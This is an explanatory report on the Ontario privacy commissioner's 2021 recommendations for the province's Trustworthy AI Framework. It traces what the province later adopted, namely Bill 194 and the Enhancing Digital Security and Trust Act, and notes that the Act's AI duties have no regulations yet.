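# The Ontario privacy commissioner's 2021 comments on the province's Trustworthy AI Framework, and what Ontario later adopted

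## What was Ontario proposing in 2021, and who was consulted?

In June 2021 Patricia Kosseim, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC), who oversees the province's laws on access to government records and personal privacy, sent the provincial government 14 recommendations on governing its own use of artificial intelligence (AI). She was responding to a public consultation on the Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework (the Framework), a set of policies and guidance that the province had so far only sketched. Her submission, *IPC Comments on the Ontario Government's Consultation on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), came more than three years before Ontario had either a law or a cabinet directive on the subject.

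### The commissioner and the two privacy laws

According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Role and Mandate*, the Legislative Assembly appoints the commissioner, who reports to it and is independent of the government of the day. Her office, which dates from 1987, decides appeals from people who have asked a public body for records, investigates privacy complaints, and comments on proposed legislation and programs. The submission was one of these comments, so it was advice that the government was free to ignore.

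Even in an active case, her power to give orders was limited. Brian Beamish (2019), then commissioner, described the limits in an *Open Letter* to the minister consulting on data policy. The office could make orders about access to records. On privacy, it could order a public body to stop unlawfully collecting personal information and to destroy what it had gathered. On complaints about how the body used or disclosed information, the office could only make recommendations. In most cases, that would have been all it could do about a ministry that fed data it already held into a badly designed AI system.

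Two statutes supply most of the rules for public bodies. The Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA) applied, by Beamish's count, to more than 300 provincial institutions, including ministries, agencies, universities, colleges and hospitals. Its municipal counterpart (MFIPPA) applied to more than 1,200 local ones, including police services and school boards. Both laws give people a right to see government records, limit how institutions collect, use and disclose personal information, and let individuals see and correct what an institution holds about them. FIPPA institutions must also take reasonable steps to ensure personal information is accurate before they use it, a duty that is harder to meet when a machine draws the inferences. In 2019, Beamish complained that the two laws, by then three decades old, kept falling behind the technology.

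### From a data strategy to an AI framework

The 2021 consultation grew out of a broader one about data. The Government of Ontario started work on a data strategy in February 2019, and that summer it published *Discussion paper 1* (2019), the first of three, on public trust in the data economy. It took comments until 6 September. According to the government's *Data Strategy consultation* (2019), three roundtables in Toronto drew 16 technology executives, 41 people from civil society, academia and industry, and 82 members of the public.

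AI was a side topic, but the province did ask how to make automated decision systems more transparent. Beamish urged it to "move swiftly" and adopt a directive like the federal one that had taken effect that April. Under the federal directive, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that rates the risk of an automated decision system. It must also tell people beforehand that it will use such a system and explain the decision afterwards. Beamish saw a directive as a starting point that legislation might later replace. The office had already asked for mandatory rules inside government, though not yet for a statute, two years before Kosseim's submission.

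In June 2020 the province followed with something softer, two draft documents posted on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and comment on it. It labelled them "alpha", meaning a first rough version. One draft dealt with transparency. The other, the Government of Ontario's *AI Principles*, had six points for the ethical use of data-driven technology, which the drafters wrote after surveying principles from other jurisdictions, particularly the United States and the European Union. Readers replied that they needed clearer guidance on responsible use. The Open Government Partnership's *Action plan* (2021) records that Ontario then made trustworthy AI the theme of its next plan for the partnership, an international body in which governments and civil society groups draw up promises of reform together.

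Police use of AI had given Ontario a reason to act quickly. David Reevely (2021), in *To set rules for AI in government, Ontario has to decide what 'government' means*, recounts the discovery in 2020 that numerous Canadian forces, including the Ontario Provincial Police and the Toronto police, had used facial recognition software from Clearview AI, an American company that had scraped billions of images of people without their consent. Beamish publicly complained that the police should have consulted his office first.

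On 30 April 2021 the province published its finished data strategy, *Ontario's Digital and Data Strategy*, which promised the province's first AI framework, with "beta" guidelines and principles to follow that spring. The principles seem to have been late. The Open Government Partnership's *Guide implementation of Ontario's Alpha Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance through public consultation*, which sets out Ontario's commitment on the subject, describes the beta version as still unreleased. Ontario also conceded there that it had no official guidance on the use of AI technologies.

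### Three commitments and nine actions

The consultation opened a week after the strategy, on 7 May 2021, and closed on 4 June. The province put forward three draft commitments:

- **No AI in secret.** People would know when, why and how the government used algorithms, and what rights they had if harm followed.
- **AI use Ontarians can trust.** Rules and tools would match the risk of each use.
- **AI that serves all Ontarians.** The benefits would reach the province's diverse communities, and individual rights would come first.

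Each commitment had three potential actions, which members of the public ranked in a survey. The table lists all nine in the order respondents chose, according to the Government of Ontario's *Consultation* (2021).

| Draft commitment | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in secret | Give people rights to address bias created by AI, such as rights to contest a result or opt out | Tell people when they are dealing with a machine or when an algorithm has made a decision about them | Make clear how Ontario collects data for use in algorithms |
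| AI use Ontarians can trust | Test algorithms continuously for bias and risk, and check whether they need audits or human oversight | Recommend updates to Ontario's rules, laws and guidance, including whether to take a risk-based approach | Assess whether to use an algorithmic assessment tool |
| AI that serves all Ontarians | Require organizations to take steps against potential harms, for instance through data set and documentation requirements | Assess whether to prohibit AI in some uses where vulnerable people face extremely high risk | Develop a standard for "trustworthy AI" with sector leaders and civil society, and certify vendors against it |

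The wording of one example under the first commitment has changed since the consultation. The province's page now lists a "right to plain language". The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *Consultation Submission regarding Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2021), which reproduces all nine actions as they stood during the consultation, has a "right to explainability" in the same place. The two rights differ, since a refusal letter can be written in plain language without explaining how the system reached its answer.

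The province wrote, "To start, we will create guidelines for the government's use of AI." It was not proposing a law, and its nine actions were similarly tentative. Two were to assess whether to do something, and the only one that mentioned legislation was to deliver recommendations about it. This approach fits poorly with the rights the province described. Its vision of success under the first commitment included a right to contest a decision if the government had made an error, but a person wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm cannot ordinarily enforce a guideline.

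### What the province heard

The Ontario Digital Service, the government's digital office, ran the consultation. People could fill in a survey, email a paper or join virtual events hosted by community groups. According to the Open Government Partnership, 30 groups took part, there were five public meetings, and a panel of six people from outside government oversaw the process. Ontario acknowledged that it had failed to reach some populations.

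The survey is weak evidence of what Ontarians wanted. It was open and anonymous, according to the Ontario Digital Service's *Developing Ontario's Artificial Intelligence Framework Survey Dataset*, so respondents selected themselves. They also ranked actions only within each group of three. The top choices were rights to address bias, continuous testing, and required steps against harm. Updating the rules and laws came second in its group, behind testing, but the ranking doesn't show whether the people who put testing first thought a statute was unnecessary or just less urgent. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association refused to rank the actions because it considered all of them necessary and feared that the province would drop whatever came second or third.

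In their comments, people worried about their privacy and wanted to know when the government was using an algorithm on them, and for what. They wanted to be able to contest harmful results and get a human review on request. Some suggested a public inventory of the tools in use. Others asked for independent review and regular audits, for the same rules to apply to companies that provide services to the government, and for alternatives at least as good as the AI-based services.

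The province said it would publish actions under each commitment in fall 2021, and that those actions would make up the Framework. It filed its action plan, which had an end date of April 2022, with the Open Government Partnership on 7 September. Late that month, Reevely was still reporting that Kaleed Rasheed, the associate minister in charge of digital government, would deliver rules in the fall.

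### Who asked for legislation

Several of the institutions that submitted comments thought guidelines were the wrong instrument, or at least insufficient. The Law Commission of Ontario, the province's law reform agency, made the fullest case in *Ontario's Trustworthy AI Framework* (2021). It argued that ethical guidelines are unspecific and depend on voluntary compliance, so they can supplement legal duties but not replace them. A statute would apply the same requirements to every body within its scope, and later changes would need legislative and public review. The Law Commission wanted the statute to cover all governments, agencies, courts and tribunals under provincial jurisdiction, because municipalities, police services and child welfare agencies had used some of the riskiest systems elsewhere.

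It also asked the province not to buy or operate any high-risk AI until the Framework was in force, and not to exempt systems already running. It referred to the European Commission's draft AI rules of April 2021 for a list of high-risk systems, which includes those used for policing and for deciding who gets public benefits. The pause was arguably a bigger request than the request for a statute, since it would have delayed projects immediately.

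The Ontario Human Rights Commission took a similar position in its *Consultation on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework*, a letter dated 14 June, ten days after the consultation closed. The Commission wanted the Framework enacted in legislation and regulations, but asked only for caution until then. It also wanted an independent oversight body with the power to deal with systemic problems and hold the government accountable. As one example from Ontario's public sector, it cited a 2020 review of the Peel District School Board. The review found that the board vetted prospective teachers with an algorithm that favoured people who resembled earlier successful hires, and that it appeared to be screening out qualified racialized candidates.

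The province quoted both submissions without naming either source. Its summary of what it heard about secrecy begins with a passage from the Law Commission on the "black box" problem, and its summary on trust begins with one from the Human Rights Commission. But the province's own list of what people had told it described the request for legislation as one for "clear rules, processes, and tools", and the word "legislation" appears only in the Human Rights Commission passage.

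The Canadian Civil Liberties Association argued that guidance would be inadequate "without the force of law". It proposed that the law require a published impact assessment before an AI system is used, and give people a right to object to automated decisions, with limited exceptions. The Ontario Nonprofit Network (ONN), which speaks for the province's 58,000 nonprofits, focused on people who rely on public services. In its *Submission on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* (2021), ONN asked for a legal and regulatory framework, especially for programs that the government must provide by right, such as social assistance and health care. It also asked for ways to seek redress when an AI decision does harm.

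The Vector Institute, an AI research centre that the province helps to fund, and the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute disagreed. In their joint *Response to Consultation on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* (2021), they wrote that conventional regulation might be "ineffectual or even counterproductive" for AI. They noted that New York City's attempt to regulate automated decisions had largely failed because the participants could not agree on a definition. They proposed starting with pilots on a few high-stakes government decisions, then focusing on auditing systems in use instead of reviewing them once beforehand.

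They also disliked the European list that the Law Commission wanted to adopt, because they thought it covered whole fields, such as education and policing, where the stakes for individuals are high but large-scale bad outcomes do not necessarily follow. This is a fair objection to a fixed list but a weaker one to legislation, since a statute can also require audits, and the two institutes themselves wanted a legal framework to encourage independent certification bodies.

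Kosseim's position differed from those of both camps. She supported the three commitments, called the planned guidelines an "important early step", and deliberately kept her recommendations general. She recommended strong independent oversight, but in June 2021 she did not expressly ask the province to put the Framework into law.

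## What did the commissioner's submission recommend?

Kosseim sent the submission to Peter Bethlenfalvy, the president of Ontario's Treasury Board, on 4 June 2021, the last day of the consultation. In her covering letter, Kosseim (2021) described it as "preliminary views" on how the government might better define the Framework's scope, specificity and accountability measures. She mostly called her 14 numbered points "considerations", though her office later called them recommendations. In some she asked for something definite, such as publishing the purpose of every AI system, while in others she only asked the province to clarify or consider something.

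### What the Framework would cover

Kosseim first recommended that the province define "algorithm" and "AI", which its draft used loosely. An algorithm is any set of instructions for solving a problem, and it need not run on a computer. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario defined AI as the use of computation to analyze data according to a generalized model of the world, with outputs that affect its surroundings. People can write such a model by hand, or, in machine learning, a computer can derive one statistically from training data. For automated decision-making, Kosseim borrowed the federal definition, which covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers".

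These definitions could determine who has rights under the Framework. Kosseim gave the example of a program that evaluates applications for a government benefit against fixed criteria, which she thought was likely an algorithm but not an AI system. Her own definitions don't quite settle this, since they also count hand-written models as AI. If the Framework covered only AI, someone wrongly refused a benefit by such a program could not rely on the Framework. The same program could fall under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), whose definition of an automated decision system includes rules-based systems.

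Kosseim asked only that everyone understand the framework's scope in the same way, whether the province chose a broad scope or a narrow one. A broad scope makes sense because a person's rights over a decision shouldn't depend on the technology behind it, while a narrow one allows more specific rules.

Her second recommendation was to specify which institutions the Framework would cover, and she gave examples of how widely the public sector already used AI. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto used past visits, the weather and events scheduled nearby to predict how many patients would come to its emergency department. Some universities monitored remote exams with software that checked students' webcam video, microphone audio, and mouse and keyboard activity for signs of cheating. Police services were exploring facial recognition. The province had worked with outside organizations to count the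 people in cars using its high-occupancy toll lanes, and it offered business owners a chatbot that answered questions about grants.

Kosseim asked the province to clarify which "program areas and/or ministries" the commitments covered, but she did not say that they should extend to bodies other than ministries, such as hospitals, universities and police services. The Ontario Human Rights Commission did say so in the same consultation, and named education, policing, health care, corrections and social assistance. The consultation paper seemed to focus on public-facing systems, and Kosseim wanted the province to also consider those it used for policy development, forecasting and cybersecurity. She accepted that some of these might need a degree of confidentiality.

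The third recommendation was to apply the Framework to the whole life of a system. Kosseim used a model from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose stages run from design and data collection through testing, deployment and monitoring. Institutions can become involved at any of these stages, because some build their own systems, some have a vendor adapt a product, and others subscribe to a finished tool online. A subscriber has no say over the training data but still takes on the risks that come from it. The narrower federal directive applied only to systems in live use and excluded test environments, although departments had to assess a system and prepare to test its data for bias before launch.

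### Transparency and accountability

Kosseim supported the commitment to "no AI in secret" because access laws like FIPPA are based on the idea that people need information about what their government does. AI can make that information hard to get. A machine learning model may be too complex for anyone to follow how it reaches a result, a vendor may withhold details to protect its intellectual property, or a model may be part of a larger, poorly documented system.

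AI models that nobody can interpret also weaken the right to correct personal information. Under FIPPA, a person whose correction request is not granted can have a statement of disagreement attached to the record. This is a workable remedy for a wrong address, but it does little about a biased inference inside such a model.

The province had linked its proposed rights to bias, and in recommendation 4 Kosseim asked it to let people contest errors of every kind. A system can treat all groups alike and still be wrong because of faulty software, bad data or an unsuitable method. Ontario's own description of success already mentioned a right to contest errors, so on individual decisions she was mostly asking the province to be consistent. She went further by asking that people be able to challenge whether a system should be used at all, since an accurate and unbiased system might still harm a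 group by making surveillance of that group easier.

People need information to make challenges like that, and recommendation 5 covered what the province should provide. Kosseim wanted it to tell people what data it collected for its algorithms, so that they could check the data for accuracy. She also wanted it to publish the purpose of each AI system and find ways to show publicly that the system was achieving it. In her view, people should be able to call for an end to a system if the evidence showed that it no longer worked. Federal departments already had to publish information on how effective their automated decision systems were.

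The commissioner did not ask for a public register of AI systems, which the Law Commission of Ontario and the Human Rights Commission both wanted to make mandatory. But a government that published the purpose of every system would already have most of the information needed for a register.

Recommendation 6 was to add accountability as a fourth commitment, since the draft mentioned it only in passing. Kosseim drew on a resolution adopted in October 2020 by the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of privacy and data protection regulators. Her office is listed as a co-sponsor in the French text, *Résolution sur la responsabilisation dans le développement et l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2020). In the English text, *Adopted Resolution on Accountability in the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), accountability means complying with privacy rules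 and being able to demonstrate it. A ministry could therefore be open about its use of AI and still not be accountable if it had no evidence that it followed the rules.

The Assembly urged organizations to consider 12 measures, and nearly all of them have some counterpart in Kosseim's submission. The submission largely lacks one of them, human intervention in an automated decision at the affected person's request. Kosseim asked for criteria on when human oversight is required, which differs from a right to request it.

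She proposed four building blocks for the new commitment:

- an internal governance structure with clear roles and a record of important decisions, such as who signed off on a risk assessment
- a designated role responsible for AI oversight, which members of the public could contact with questions
- standards for when to consult others, for example by taking the design of a high-risk system to a review board
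- channels for reporting illegal or unauthorized uses of AI without fear of reprisal

A government could introduce most of these measures by instructing its own staff. The reporting channel is harder to introduce this way, because an employee who reports a manager needs protection that the manager cannot take away. The Human Rights Commission wanted legislation to include a whistleblowing mechanism.

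### Risk and privacy

In the submission's section on risk, Kosseim explained why machine learning fits badly with the principles behind privacy law. Institutions are supposed to limit the personal information they collect, but models typically perform best when trained on large, varied sets of it. They are also supposed to use information for the purpose they collected it for, yet organizations commonly reuse existing data for training. Limits on how long an institution keeps data are also hard to apply, because a model can retain what it learned from a record after the institution deletes that record.

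Kosseim asked the province to clarify whether its risk-based approach would apply to every use of AI, including those that do not involve personal information. Institutions often de-identify data before sharing it, which means altering it so that it no longer points to particular people. She cited research in which machine learning models re-identified large portions of data sets that people had thought safe. If a rule applies only to systems that use personal information, a ministry might skip a privacy review because its data names nobody, and then run a model that can work out who the people are.

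In recommendation 7, the commissioner mainly argued that one assessment would not be enough. Algorithmic impact assessments mostly examine whether a system is fair and whether people can explain and audit it. They don't replace a privacy impact assessment, a structured review of how a system collects, uses and discloses personal information. They also test cybersecurity less thoroughly than a threat assessment or a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the system.

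Kosseim encouraged the province to publish its risk assessments "wherever feasible", or at least summaries where appropriate. This was weaker than the federal requirement at the time, under which departments had to release the final results of their algorithmic impact assessments. A later version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to release these results before a system goes into use.

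In recommendation 8, Kosseim suggested that certain changes should trigger a fresh assessment, such as a new use or a decline in effectiveness. She gave the hypothetical example of police using facial recognition in high-security facilities, with safeguards designed for that setting. If they then extended it to general surveillance in other kinds of facilities, the original assessment would be of little use in judging the new risks. Federal departments had to update an assessment when a system's functions or scope changed, but that rule did not list a decline in effectiveness as a trigger.

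Kosseim relied most directly on the federal directive in Recommendation 9, which dealt with human oversight. The directive has four levels, based on how seriously a decision could affect people's rights, health or economic interests and how reversible the effects are. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but at the upper two, people must intervene at specific points and make the final decision. Training requirements also rise, from none at the first level to recurring courses at the fourth, where the department must be able to verify that employees took them. A system at the fourth level also needs the federal Treasury Board's approval to operate.

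Kosseim asked Ontario to set similar criteria for when a human must be involved, and to provide funding and institutional structures as well as training. This was sensible, because an official with too many files and too little time may simply approve whatever the system produces. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association raised the same problem by quoting a passage in the European Commission's draft rules about "automation bias", the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Human oversight has limits that money and training don't remove. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025) later emphasized that it is not an adequate remedy for a system that is badly designed or used for the wrong task.

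In recommendation 10, Kosseim asked the province to explain how its AI plans fitted with its changing privacy laws. Recent amendments to FIPPA had allowed ministries to share personal information with each other and with data integration units for certain purposes, but it was unclear how much those units would use AI. Ontario was also considering a privacy law for the private sector. Since companies supply many government systems, she wanted people to have consistent rights over automated decisions in both sectors.

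### Prohibitions and oversight

In recommendation 11, Kosseim asked the province to consider prohibiting uses of AI that have a significant negative impact on the human rights of Ontarians in general, as well as those that pose extreme risks to vulnerable people. Mass surveillance is an obvious candidate because it can affect everyone. A prohibition could also be temporary. In 2019, California banned facial recognition in police body cameras for three years, reportedly to allow time to develop safeguards.

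In one of her firmer requests, she also asked that the Framework include a warning like one in British government guidance, which tells officials to consider whether an automated system is appropriate before they use it. She said a commitment to caution about high-risk AI would help people trust the province's strategy, "particularly in the absence of strong legislative requirements, oversight mechanisms, or technical controls".

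In Recommendation 12, Kosseim called for strong, independent oversight that would let an overseer audit AI systems without waiting for a complaint, and let individuals challenge outcomes and obtain redress. She reasoned that oversight can't depend entirely on people who complain. An applicant might discover that she was wrongly refused, but she would struggle to show that a system refuses people like her too often, because she sees only her own file.

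Kosseim did not say who the overseer should be, but she offered to help develop a model. The Law Commission had supported independent oversight in an earlier report but was less certain about which body should provide it. Kosseim's own office, the Human Rights Commission, the Ombudsman and the province's proposed data authority all had some claim to a role. Without coordination, people might not know where to complain about an unfair decision.

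Her last two recommendations were about how to develop the Framework. In recommendation 13, she urged the province to build on its existing rules. FIPPA already requires accuracy, officials have long been expected to give reasons under administrative law, and government institutions are already supposed to keep good records. Building on these rules would prevent a ministry from treating AI as too new for the ministry's ordinary duties to apply.

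In recommendation 14, Kosseim asked what it means for AI to "serve all Ontarians". Her office had faced a similar question when it considered "Responsible Use of Data for Good" as one of its priorities. Its advisers asked what "good" meant, whose good was at stake, who would decide, and whether some limits should apply regardless of the benefits. She recommended broad consultation on these questions because the province planned to certify vendors against a standard for "trustworthy AI" that it had not yet defined.

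### Did Kosseim ask for binding rules?

Commissioner Kosseim welcomed guidelines as a first step, but wrote that she was not "setting out specific policy directions or proposals". The Law Times' *Groups share submissions to consultation for proposed Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework* reported that the Human Rights Commission wanted legislation and that Kosseim wanted clearer definitions and coverage of the whole AI life cycle.

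Her office's later account supports this reading. *Access and Privacy* (2022), the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's annual report for 2021, commended the province's "principles-based approach" to AI and did not list an AI statute among the office's recommendations. The report also describes the office's advice on Ontario's digital identity program, on which the province had consulted in August 2021. The office said success would depend on a "comprehensive statutory privacy framework", so it was evidently willing to ask for legislation when it thought a program needed it.

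The annual report makes the AI recommendations sound firmer than they were. It says the office recommended clear "no-go zones" for AI, but in June 2021 Kosseim encouraged the province to consider whether AI was inappropriate in other situations. The original wording is better evidence of what she asked for.

Kosseim's recommendations arguably still implied binding rules. An independent auditor needs the power to obtain records from an unwilling ministry. Redress requires someone who can change a decision or order a new one. A prohibition has little force if a ministry can exempt itself. Voluntary principles provide none of this, and her call for caution where legislative requirements are weak suggests that she knew it.

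In two of the documents Kosseim cited, privacy regulators supported changing privacy law. In the 2020 resolution, the Global Privacy Assembly encouraged governments to consider amending their privacy laws to make accountability for AI a clear legal obligation. When it surveyed its members beforehand, 68% of the 38 that responded called legislative change the most important step governments could take. In the other document, *Effective privacy and access to information legislation in a data driven society* (2019), Canada's federal, provincial and territorial commissioners asked for modernized laws, mandatory privacy impact assessments and the power to conduct audits, issue orders and impose fines. But Kosseim cited the 2019 resolution only to show that AI challenges privacy principles. She did not repeat either call for legislation, so the two documents are better evidence of what privacy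 regulators generally wanted than of what she asked Ontario to do in 2021.

Rules can also be binding without being a statute, as the federal directive is. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says such directives set mandatory requirements for federal organizations. The Treasury Board issued this one under the Financial Administration Act and can use any measure the Act allows against those who don't comply. Ontario could have followed most of Kosseim's advice on risk assessment, re-assessment and human oversight by issuing a similar order to its ministries.

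Such an order would not have been enough to carry out recommendation 12. The federal directive is the government's instruction to itself, and its chief information officer can grant exceptions. It requires departments to tell people about "any applicable recourse options that are available to them", but it doesn't create any. Kosseim's office could only recommend remedies for the misuse of personal information, so giving it or another independent body the power to impose them would have required legislation. She did not say so in 2021, and her office did not call for binding rules until 2023.

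## When did the commissioner call for binding rules, and what law followed?

On 25 May 2023, almost two years after the submission, Kosseim's office called for binding rules on government AI. Ontario passed a statute in November 2024, but its main AI duties apply only to public bodies listed in a regulation, and by the fall of 2026 no regulation listed any.

### The Framework after 2021

In its action plan, the province had promised to decide by April 2022 how it would put its AI guidance into practice. The Open Government Partnership lists four milestones: Ontario was to publish its beta principles for ethical AI, amend existing government rules by December 2021 to include the guidance, consult the public again that winter, and then draw up an adoption plan, possibly as "a charter or framework".

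The province did publish the beta principles. One of them, quoted in the Law Commission of Ontario's *Submission To Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024), promised people a meaningful explanation when automation made or helped make a decision. It is unclear whether Ontario met the next two milestones, and the Framework was late. In May 2023 a minister's spokesperson said the government was developing it, according to FIPA's *Ontario urged to develop guardrails on public sector use of AI*, a reprinted news story. In June 2024 the Government of Ontario's web page, *Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework*, still described the Framework as being developed.

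The province kept the three commitments from the consultation as "priorities" but later weakened the third, "AI that serves all Ontarians". In 2024 the Law Commission quoted it as guaranteeing processes to "challenge decisions made with the use of AI". In the current version of the page, the Government of Ontario promises processes to "learn more about decisions made with the use of AI", so someone who learns why a program refused her a benefit may still have no way to reverse the refusal.

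### The 2023 joint statement

Kosseim's office and the Ontario Human Rights Commission, which had wanted legislation since 2021, called for binding rules in their *Joint statement by the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario* (2023). They commended the Framework as a foundation but pressed the government to move quickly on "a binding set of robust and granular rules" for AI in the public sector.

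Some of their reasons, such as bias and decisions that people cannot understand or challenge, had already come up in 2021. Others were newer. They warned that generative AI, which produces text and other content, can make errors that make it harder to hold the government accountable. They also noted that neither the European Union's proposed AI Act nor the federal government's Bill C-27, which included an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would cover Ontario's public sector. That left Ontario to write the rules for its own institutions.

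The two bodies did not specify a statute, and for ministries a cabinet directive could have met their request. But binding rules for the whole public sector, including municipalities and police services, probably required legislation.

Kosseim repeated the request at the Premier's office on 29 June 2023, in remarks her office later listed as *IPC and OHRC Meeting at the Office of the Premier of Ontario* (2024). According to the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Bill 194, Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector*, the Commission and Kosseim's office also began meeting with the responsible ministry to advise on guidance for generative AI and other parts of the Framework.

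### Bill 194 and its critics

The government introduced Bill 194 on 13 May 2024, as the law firm Blakes reported in *New Ontario Bill 194 to Regulate Public Sector Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The bill's first schedule contained the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act (the Act), which deals with cyber security, AI and children's data. The second schedule amended FIPPA. The Act left nearly all of its AI rules to regulations, which cabinet or a minister can make without a vote in the legislature.

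Kosseim responded on 24 June with the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Written Submission on Bill 194* (2024). She supported the bill's aims but wrote that its first schedule had none of the guardrails from the 2023 statement. She asked for amendments and supplied the wording for many of them, whereas in 2021 she had mostly asked the province to clarify some points and consider others.

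The commissioner's main request on AI was to put principles into the statute. AI systems would have to be valid and reliable, safe, protective of privacy, transparent, accountable, and affirming of human rights. She explained what each principle would require. A valid and reliable system, for instance, would have to meet independent testing standards before a public body adopted it. Accountability would include algorithmic and privacy impact assessments, a way for people to challenge decisions made about them, and review by an independent body that could require corrections. Regulations could fill in the details, with stricter rules for riskier systems.

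She also wanted the Act to prohibit some uses of AI, whereas in 2021 she had only encouraged the province to consider prohibitions. She suggested a list similar to the one in the European Union's AI Act, which bans, for example, social scoring that leads to unfair treatment and the building of facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, as Clearview AI had done.

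Kosseim objected that the bill made the government solely responsible for checking compliance, with no means of enforcement and no consequences for breaking the rules. One of her proposed clauses would have confirmed that her office kept its existing powers under the privacy laws. The clause would have added little, since those powers concern records and personal information and don't extend to whether an AI system works. She also asked for a body that could enforce the AI principles, a much bigger change, but did not say that her own office should be that body.

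The commissioner also made several recommendations about how the government would make and enforce the rules. She asked the government to require public consultation before any regulation, and to require the minister to consult her office about rules that affect privacy or access. She also wanted to protect employees who report breaches of the Act, with fines of up to $5,000 for anyone who retaliates against them. The bill's whistleblower clause covered only breaches of FIPPA.

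The Law Commission complained that the AI provisions were too brief, at a page and a half, and that they did not mention human rights. In its submission of 15 November 2024, it asked that the duties apply to every public sector entity that uses AI. It proposed a mandatory public registry of AI systems. It also proposed notifying anyone affected by a decision that AI made or aided, and telling them of their right to contest it. It wanted a separate AI commissioner, appointed by the legislature, who would review the law within two years.

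The Law Commission also argued that the bill excluded AI in criminal justice and the courts, where the risks are highest. This seems overstated for policing, because the bill covered all institutions under MFIPPA, including municipal police services. A regulation could therefore reach them, though the bill did not require one. On 29 October 2026, Law360 Canada's *Ontario urged to regulate AI use in criminal justice sector* reported that a major law reform institute was recommending a broad framework for AI in criminal justice.

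A reasonable argument for leaving details to regulation is that AI changes quickly, and cabinet can amend a regulation faster than the legislature can amend a statute. The OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), an entry in its catalogue of AI policies, describes such a law as a "durable foundation" whose requirements the government can refine as risks and technologies change. The government also promised to consult Kosseim's office, the Human Rights Commission and outside experts on the regulations, according to the release *Ontario Strengthening Cyber Security and Protecting People Online*.

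Kosseim accepted that the approach was "understandable in a rapidly changing environment", but her own proposal kept most of the flexibility, because a ban on social scoring does not go out of date with each new model. Flexibility is a good reason to put technical standards in a regulation, but a weak reason to leave a statute without settling which public bodies must obey it.

The bill passed with only one significant amendment, an exemption for the Legislative Assembly, according to Fasken's *Ontario's Public Sector Cyber Security Legislation Receives Royal Assent* (2024). Cardy (2025) agrees in *Ontario's new public sector cybersecurity and AI law now in force* and adds that the final version did not address the commissioner's concerns. The bill received Royal Assent on 25 November 2024 (Mondaq, *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024*), ten days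 after the date of the Law Commission's submission.

### What the Act requires

The *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers from the input it receives" to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. This definition may exclude the program in Kosseim's 2021 example, which checks benefit applications against fixed criteria, unless a regulation adds it. But it covers publicly available tools as well as systems that a public body buys or builds, so an employee's use of a free chatbot could count.

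The Act can apply to children's aid societies, school boards, and institutions under FIPPA and MFIPPA. But the duties in sections 5 and 6 apply only to entities that a regulation prescribes, and only when they use AI in prescribed circumstances.

| Section | Duty of a prescribed entity | What the Act leaves to regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 5(2) | Inform the public about its use of the AI system | What to publish, when and how, and any exemptions |
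| 5(3) | Develop and implement an accountability framework | The framework's form and content, and who is responsible for what |
| 5(4) | Manage the risks of using the system | The steps to take |
| 5(5) | Use the system according to set requirements | The requirements, such as a limit to specified purposes |
| 5(6) | Obey prohibitions on AI use | The prohibitions |
| 6(2) | Disclose information about its use of AI, and have a person oversee that use and provide further information | What to disclose, and how the oversight works |

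These duties therefore have no effect until the government decides who must comply, in what circumstances and how. Section 8 also lets the minister set technical standards for AI, but only for entities that the minister prescribes.

Even then, a breach would have few consequences. Under section 12, the Act creates no private law duty of care, so someone harmed by an AI system could not rely on the Act to establish the duty needed for a negligence claim. Under section 13, a failure to comply does not affect the validity of a decision. Suppose a regulation required a person to oversee a system that screens benefit applications, and a ministry let the system run unsupervised. A rejected applicant could not overturn the decision just because the ministry had broken the Act, although she might have other grounds, such as an unfair procedure.

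The Act has no provision for independent oversight, no offences and no penalties, and it does not mention the commissioner. Her powers under the privacy laws continue, and section 14 gives those laws priority over the Act if the two conflict.

### No AI regulation so far

The AI sections are in force but have no practical effect yet. The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought sections 1 to 16 of the Act into force on 29 January 2025.

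The government made two regulations under the Act in March 2026, and both took effect on 1 July. The first, *O. Reg. 51/26* (2026), is about cyber security and covers many hospitals as well as colleges, universities, school boards and children's aid societies. These organizations must assess their cyber security every two years and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to the Government of Ontario's guide for them, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*. The second, *O. Reg. 52/26* (2026), requires school boards to notify parents or students when sharing a student's personal digital information with outside software providers. The law firm Hicks Morley noted in *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026) that the government had issued no regulation on AI.

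The cyber security rules apply to much of the broader public sector (publicly funded bodies outside the ministries). The government could impose AI duties on the same hospitals and universities in the same way but has not committed to doing so. In *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario*, it says only that it will keep consulting "as we consider potential requirements for the broader public sector". On 9 September 2026, the OECD still described the Act's expected benefits as dependent on whether "regulations are approved". Ontario released an AI industrial strategy on 30 November, but the accompanying new rules were about data centres, according to *Ontario moving ahead with plan to charge AI data centres more* (Freeman, 2026).

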